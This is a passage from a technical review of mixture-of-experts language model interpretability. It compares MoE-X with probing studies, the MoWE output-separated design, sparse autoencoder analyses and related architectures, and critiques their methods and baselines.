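Shi and colleagues class the transcoder with methods that replace part of a model's computation rather than only reconstruct its activations. A transcoder with 16,384 features for the dense chess model would have the same shape as MoE-X's wide code, without the gates. A good model to train it on would be the dense one that supplies MoE-X's starting weights, after as much further training as MoE-X gets. If the transcoder also had about 166 active units, the remaining difference would be whether the wide layer was trained with the model or afterwards. Since SAEs vary between training runs, and transcoders may too, both methods would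 need several runs and some tuning.

Training an SAE on MoE-X would also help check the claim. If the wide code already separates concepts well, SAE features from the same layer should score only slightly higher than the layer's neurons. A large improvement would mean the neurons still mix concepts that an SAE can separate.

Tests with labelled concepts don't need an explainer or a scorer. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts in text and code using 1 to 64 neurons, without using an SAE. The same classifiers could be trained on SAE features to compare them directly with neurons. As with coverage, the comparison would need equal numbers of candidate neurons and features.

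None of these tests shows that the model uses a neuron in the way its description suggests. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature can have a good description and still play no part in the network's computation, and that stronger claims require changing the feature and measuring the effect. One could test the neuron that responds to times of day by setting it to zero and checking whether predictions get worse where "evening" follows "in the", but stay the same elsewhere. Repeating this for a few hundred neurons and a few hundred SAE features, with the same limit on how much each change may disturb the model overall, would show which kind of description better predicts the model's behaviour.

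## Testing the idea against later models and designs

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how sparse routing affects readability in models other than MoE-X. Herbst and colleagues found that neurons inside the experts of ordinary mixtures are less polysemantic than neurons in dense models. Mankash and colleagues found that the outputs of an ordinary mixture are harder to describe than those of a dense model, and that they became readable only when each expert had its own output coordinates. Much of the conflict arises because Herbst and colleagues scored neurons inside the experts, while Mankash and colleagues scored the layer's output.

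### Neurons in ordinary mixtures

Herbst and colleagues tested six dense models and six mixture-of-experts models, including Mixtral 8×7B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The mixture-of-experts models have ordinary routers and no ReLU experts, so they share only the basic structure with MoE-X.

Their method, k-sparse probing, limits a classifier to $k$ neurons. For each of 58 concepts, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. Sixteen concepts are parts of speech, 12 come from LaTeX (a typesetting language), 20 come from programming code, and ten are simple text patterns, such as a token that contains a digit. To choose the neurons, they compared each one's average activation on tokens with the concept ($y = 1$) and without it ($y = 0$):

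$$a_j = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[z_j \mid y=1] - \mathbb{E}[z_j \mid y=0]\,\right|$$

They kept the $k$ neurons with the largest difference, trained a classifier on them, and measured its F1 score on the quarter of the tokens held out from training. They repeated this for values of $k$ from 1 to 64, in every layer and every expert, and reported the best result for each concept. If a single neuron represents a concept cleanly, $k = 1$ should do almost as well as $k = 64$, but the score should rise with $k$ if the model spreads the concept over many neurons.

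In all four groups of concepts, the mixtures did better than dense models with similar numbers of active parameters. The gap was largest at $k = 1$, where the best experts were often already close to their highest scores.

To control for stored parameters, Herbst and colleagues also compared two models of equal total size. OLMoE-1B-7B has about 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token, while the dense OLMo-7B, from the same family, uses all 7 billion. OLMoE scored clearly higher, and they concluded that sparse routing matters more than capacity. But OLMoE has about 1,050,000 expert neurons (16 layers of 64 experts with 1,024 neurons each), while OLMo-7B has about 352,000 neurons. The extra width could partly explain OLMoE's higher score, which would fit the premise behind MoE-X.

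Scores also rose as routing became sparser. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts for each token, had noticeably lower scores than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth. If this trend holds, the industry's move towards more, smaller experts is making models easier to interpret as a side effect.

### Advantages the probes give to mixtures

The trend could also come from the number of experts, which rises with routing sparsity across these six models. Having more experts gives more chances to find one with a high score.

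| Model | Experts run per token | Experts searched, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B | 2 of 8 | 256 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 768 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 6 of 66 | 1,848 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4 of 65 | 3,055 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6,144 |

In a dense model, the search covers only one candidate per layer, which makes 32 for OLMo-7B.

The experts' scores are also based on fewer tokens, because Herbst and colleagues probed each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. An average expert in Qwen3 receives a sixteenth of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves about 78 for the test, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer. They describe only a training set and a test set, so they seem to have chosen the best expert using the same test scores they report. If every probe had a true accuracy of 80% and the results were independent, the best of 6,144 experts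 would appear to reach about 95%, and the best of the 36 layers in the dense Qwen3-4B about 82%. Real probes differ in quality and are not independent, so the actual inflation is probably smaller, but it favours the models with the most experts.

Filtering the tokens can also leave far more examples than non-examples. If 95% of the tokens that reach an expert are examples of the concept, a classifier that always answers "yes" has an F1 score of 0.97 without using any neuron. In that case, the router rather than the neuron has detected the concept. The published description does not mention rebalancing the tokens after filtering.

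A neuron's score also doesn't drop for examples that the router sends to other experts. The chess metrics are stricter because such examples lower the neuron's recall.

Some evidence points the other way. Herbst and colleagues counted how many experts in a layer scored at least 95% as high as the best one, and for some concepts they found dozens. That is too many for lucky test samples alone to explain, though a lopsided mix of tokens could raise many scores at once. A good control would give the dense models the same advantages by sorting the tokens into 64 groups by similarity, probing the dense neurons separately in each group, and reporting the best group. If the gap remained, that would be strong evidence that routing changes the neurons themselves.

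Many of the concepts are also surface-level features of the text, such as digits and capital letters. Given Heap and colleagues' results on random transformers, it would be useful to see how untrained mixtures score on these concepts.

### Describing whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then described entire experts in words. They measured an expert's effect on a token by the length of its gated output, $\omega_j \lVert f_j(x) \rVert_2$, and collected the 40 passages where this was largest. As in detection scoring, a language model described the expert from 20 of these passages. A scorer then used the description to tell ten of the remaining passages from other experts' passages. Most experts had F1 scores above 0.8. One in OLMoE appears to close brackets in LaTeX, and another completes chemical suffixes such as "-amine". Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow tasks rather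 than cover broad subjects.

They then wrote new sentences to fit the descriptions of 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that most raised the expected word's score. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time. A random choice would leave it out 87.5% of the time, because OLMoE leaves out 56 of its 64 experts on every token, so the 80% figure is weak evidence.

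These simple descriptions are hard to reconcile with Lasy and colleagues' finding that the features that best predict an expert's selection fall into about 11 unrelated groups. Both results can be right, because the descriptions and the test passages come from the same 40 passages, an expert's strongest out of roughly 62,500. An expert could have a large effect on one task and a moderate effect on many others. For MoE-X, this is a reason to keep describing individual neurons.

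### Giving each expert its own outputs

Mankash and colleagues changed what an expert can write. In a standard mixture, every chosen expert can affect all the output coordinates. In their Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE), every expert still reads the whole input but contributes only to its own fixed part of the output. In their language models, that part is a single coordinate:

$$y_e = \begin{cases} \omega_e\, u_e(x) & \text{if the router chooses expert } e\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

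The token's vector has 768 entries, and each layer has 768 experts, of which 38 run for each token. Each expert takes all 768 entries as input, computes eight hidden neurons and combines them into one number, $u_e(x)$, which becomes the entry of the layer's output assigned to that expert. The output therefore has at most 38 non-zero entries. Written as a wide sparse MLP, the layer has 6,144 hidden neurons, and each neuron's decoder column is zero except in its expert's assigned coordinate. Without this restriction on the decoder, the layer would be a standard mixture of experts.

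MoWE is meant to make the output coordinates readable, while MoE-X is meant to do this for the hidden neurons. To score a coordinate, Mankash and colleagues found the token in each of 1,024 passages where it was most active and ranked the passages by that activation. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, described the coordinate from the top 20 passages and then rated from 0 to 10 how well the description fitted the next 20. The score $r$ is the average rating divided by ten.

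A vague description can fit almost anything, so they also rated the same passages against a description of a different coordinate from the same layer. This shuffled description gives a score $q$, and specificity is

$$\frac{r - q}{1 - q}$$

Suppose a coordinate's own description, "measurements of distance", scores 0.6 on that coordinate's passages. If another coordinate's description scores 0.2 on them, specificity is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If the other description scores 0.5, perhaps because both coordinates mostly respond to technical text, specificity is only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A specificity of zero means that the coordinate's own description scores no better than the other one.

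They trained dense, standard and MoWE models with 19 layers on 10 billion tokens of scientific text and code. They then scored 100 coordinates in every layer of one model of each kind, and also trained SAEs on the same layer outputs.

| Units scored | Own description ($r$) | Shuffled description ($q$) | Specificity | Model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense outputs | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 2.452 |
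| Standard mixture outputs | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 | 2.220 |
| MoWE outputs | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 | 2.417 |
| SAE on dense outputs | 0.570 | 0.159 | 0.489 | – |
| SAE on MoWE outputs | 0.619 | 0.143 | 0.556 | – |

The standard mixture has the highest score before the correction and the lowest after it. Over half of the strongest passages for its coordinates were code, and different coordinates often shared the same passages. A likely reason is that some tokens produce a large output overall, so they top the list for many coordinates at once. A description such as "programming code" then fits all of those coordinates.

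MoWE scored 0.255 higher than the standard mixture (95% confidence interval 0.185 to 0.333), and it scored higher in 18 of the 19 layers. In an earlier test on one layer of smaller models, the standard mixture also scored below the dense model (0.193 against 0.388), so its low specificity is unlikely to be due to chance in one training run.

#### How much the comparison shows

The dense and standard outputs are weak baselines for MoWE. When Mankash and colleagues replaced the coordinates with randomly rotated ones, specificity stayed at 0.375 in the dense model and went from 0.268 to 0.289 in the standard mixture, so the original coordinates are no more readable than arbitrary directions. This is expected because no activation function acts on the outputs one at a time and little in training aligns concepts with them. In MoWE, rotation lowered specificity from 0.523 to 0.384, so its coordinates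 are more readable than arbitrary directions. A fairer comparison would be with the hidden neurons of the dense model, where an activation function does favour alignment.

MoWE's outputs are sparse as well as separate. Each coordinate is nonzero on about 5% of tokens, while the other two models' coordinates are almost never zero. Training a dense model that keeps only the 38 largest entries of each layer's output could distinguish the effect of sparsity from that of separation.

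MoWE's coordinates score about the same as the dense model's SAE features. They score 0.035 higher, but the confidence interval runs from −0.002 to 0.070. The scores cover only features that activate often enough to test, and on average 52% of the features in the dense model's SAEs were dead. The SAEs for MoWE left 0.3% of the variance in its outputs unexplained, compared with 6.2% for the dense model. The low figure for MoWE isn't surprising, since its outputs have at most 38 non-zero entries and each SAE used 38 active features, so it could nearly copy them.

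Separate outputs seem to make prediction much worse. The losses correspond to perplexities of about 11.6 for the dense model, 11.2 for MoWE and 9.2 for the standard mixture. MoWE's perplexity is 22% higher than the standard mixture's. The standard mixture uses 3% more computation per token and has 33% more parameters, but these differences probably explain only part of the gap. MoE-X, by comparison, was never more than 10% behind an ordinary mixture.

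MoWE's small advantage over the dense model also depends on what the comparison holds fixed. To match the computation per token, Mankash and colleagues gave the dense model only 455 hidden neurons per layer, fewer than the 768 entries in its token vectors. An earlier trial with ten layers included a dense model with as many stored parameters as MoWE. It used twice the computation per token but trained on half as many tokens, which kept total computation equal. Its best training loss was 2.828, lower than MoWE's 2.961. Under Li and colleagues' rule of equal total parameters and equal training computation, the dense model would have been the better one.

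#### Known causes and a right angle

Mankash and colleagues used an artificial task to compare coordinates with a known answer. Each example had one of 32 hidden causes, which made certain bits likely to be on in two separate strings. The model had to work out the cause from one string to predict the other. All three kinds of model got 97.8% of the bits right. In both mixtures, the choice of experts carried about 3 of the 3.47 nats needed to identify the cause. But the standard mixture blended the experts' contributions in shared coordinates, so good routing alone is not enough to produce readable outputs. In the MoWE model, each coordinate was associated with fewer causes, and deleting one expert's outputs hurt predictions for fewer causes.

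They also traced how the MoWE language model completes "A right angle is 90", where it gives "degrees" a probability of 0.715. They followed a chain of four active coordinates whose descriptions, written beforehand, all concern numbers or measurement. Setting the four to zero lowered the model's raw score for "degrees" by 1.79, while 95% of random groups from the same layers lowered it by less than 0.15. Yet the probability fell only to 0.670. It would have fallen to about 0.29 if only the score for "degrees" had changed, so zeroing the coordinates must also have lowered the scores of competing words. The four coordinates contribute to the answer, but much of their effect is not specific to "degrees".

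Copying seven coordinate values from this prompt into "A rectangle has four", at 1.5 times their original strength, made "degrees" the most likely next word instead of "sides". None of 500 random sets of coordinates did this. Mankash and colleagues chose the prompts and the strength after looking at results, so the example shows that such edits can work but doesn't establish how often they do.

### Clean neurons can produce mixed outputs

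A small example shows how the two studies can both be right. Suppose one neuron responds only to times of day and another only to currency symbols. Their decoder columns are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The layer's output is

$$y = z_1 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} + z_2 \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both neurons are perfectly monosemantic, but each output coordinate responds to both times of day and currency symbols. Routing can reduce the number of concepts an expert's neurons represent, but it does not restrict their decoder columns. Sparse routing may therefore make the hidden neurons more monosemantic while leaving the outputs as mixed as before.

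The studies also score different units. Herbst and colleagues report the best neurons for each concept, while Mankash and colleagues sample ordinary coordinates. A layer with a few excellent detectors and thousands of unreadable neurons would do well on the first test and badly on the second. Whether typical hidden neurons in ordinary mixtures are readable is still unknown.

Mixed coordinates need not mean that experts write the same things. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained SAEs with about a million features on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The output is a sum over experts, and an SAE feature begins by taking the product of that output with a row $u_i$ of the SAE's encoder. The feature's input therefore splits exactly into one term per expert:

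$$u_i \cdot y + b_i = \sum_j \omega_j\,(u_i \cdot f_j(x)) + b_i$$

This made it possible to calculate each expert's average share of each feature. Between 85 and 93% of the features had one or two experts with a share of at least 20%, although eight experts run for each token. The gates alone don't explain this concentration. In the middle of the three layers, the largest gate averaged 0.23, while the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% of the positive contributions. Most pairs of experts had almost none of these features in common.

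This suggests that experts write in different directions, which don't line up with single coordinates. The result needs some caution because, with a million features, many are very narrow. A feature that activates only on a few similar tokens will have the same main contributors each time if the router treats those tokens alike. Still, the result fits both studies, and it means that an analyst can recover a good deal of structure from a mixture's outputs without forcing experts to use separate coordinates.

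### Consequences for MoE-X

Neither study retrained MoE-X or scored its neurons, so what they imply for it is indirect.

The probing results support the idea of using a mixture, but they also suggest that MoE-X's special router may not be needed. Herbst and colleagues found the advantage of mixtures in models with ordinary routers, and on chess an ordinary mixture came within 0.004 of MoE-X's coverage. If sparser routing does produce cleaner neurons, MoE-X's setting is unpromising, because it runs two of eight experts, the same share as Mixtral, which scored lowest of the six mixtures. It would be worth training a version with 64 smaller experts, eight of them active. However, PEER has far more experts than MoE-X and scored worse on chess, so the trend may not continue indefinitely.

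None of the six mixtures has exact zeros inside its experts, so the probing results provide no evidence about the benefit of ReLU, which accounted for most of MoE-X's gain in board reconstruction.

Mankash and colleagues' results concern the step after the wide code. Yang and colleagues left the decoders unrestricted, so MoE-X's output coordinates are probably about as mixed as those of any standard mixture-of-experts layer. Its neurons can show what the layer detected, but tracing a neuron's influence into later layers requires using its whole decoder column and allowing for overlap with other columns. Combining the two designs would mean giving each of the chess model's eight experts 64 of the 512 output coordinates. Each layer would then update only 128 coordinates per token, and the losses above suggest that predictions would suffer.

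### Choosing neurons inside each expert

Another way to get exact zeros is to select the neurons directly. Mixture of Neuron Experts, from Cheng and colleagues, uses an ordinary router to choose the experts and then keeps only the most active neurons in each. The experts multiply two projections of the input, so the model can compute the first for every neuron, keep the neurons with the largest results, and skip the remaining computation for the others. The method needs no additional router weights.

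The trained models had 925 million parameters, with four of 64 experts active. Keeping half of the neurons in each chosen expert averaged 44.2% on ten tasks, compared with 43.6% for using them all and 41.3% for keeping a random half. These are averages of the ten listed scores, and the paper's own averages are about 1.5 points higher for all three. The small gain over using all the neurons comes entirely from one task, and without that task both methods average about 44%. In larger models, keeping a quarter of the neurons worked best.

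Cheng and colleagues designed the method for efficiency and measured task performance, so its effect on readability remains to be tested. It would be a useful comparison for MoE-X because it fixes the number of active neurons without using ReLU or tying the router to sparsity. With a quarter of the neurons active, it is still much denser than MoE-X, which activates about 4% of the neurons in the chosen experts. The method also adds a loss that spreads activity over the neurons within each expert, which MoE-X could use to guard against dead neurons.

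### Replacing a layer in a finished model

One can also turn a dense layer into a mixture after training. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, call their replacement a Mixture of Decoders. It keeps a hidden layer of the original size, with all its neurons active, and adds tens of thousands of experts that each rescale the output in their own way:

$$y = \Big(\sum_n a_n c_n\Big) \odot (W_{\text{dec}}\, z)$$

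Here $a_n$ is the activation of expert $n$, which is zero for all but a few experts. The vector $c_n$ holds one scaling factor for each output coordinate, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. An expert needs only $d$ weights of its own because all experts share the decoder. For GPT-2 Small, the replacement has 21,490 experts and as many parameters as a transcoder with 24,576 features.

A transcoder with 32 active features has to build its output from 32 fixed directions, whereas an expert in the Mixture of Decoders applies a full matrix to the hidden layer and can produce a much wider range of outputs. Oldfield and colleagues tested both in four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. The Mixture of Decoders damaged the models' predictions less than the transcoders did at every level of sparsity. Individual experts were about as good as transcoder features at detecting known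 concepts, such as the topic of a news article, and at steering generated text towards a theme.

Part of this accuracy comes from leaving more unexplained. Suppose the two active experts' scaling factors sum to (1.5, 0.5), and the shared part, $W_{\text{dec}}\,z$, is (2, 4). The output is (3, 2). On another token, with the same two experts active to the same degree as before, the shared part might be (−2, 4), which makes the output (−3, 2). The first coordinate has changed sign even though the experts are identical. Explaining the difference requires going back to the dense hidden neurons, which are as hard to read as before. A transcoder feature always pushes the output in the same direction, so its label is more informative about its effect.

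The method suits someone who already has a trained model and wants to know which kinds of processing a token triggers. It doesn't provide the readable hidden neurons that MoE-X is designed to produce. Oldfield and colleagues found that GELU and gated activation functions imitated the original layers much more accurately than ReLU did, so using ReLU to get exact zeros in the hidden layer would make the imitation somewhat less accurate.

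### No published replication

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of MoE-X or a larger version of it, so its scores still come from a single group. Later papers, including those by Herbst and colleagues and Mankash and colleagues, cite it as related work without testing it.

Computing power is not an obvious obstacle to replication, at least for chess, since Yang and colleagues needed only four GPUs. But anyone replicating the work would first have to resolve the paper's inconsistencies about the length of training and the router's formula. Otherwise, a different result could come from having trained a different model.
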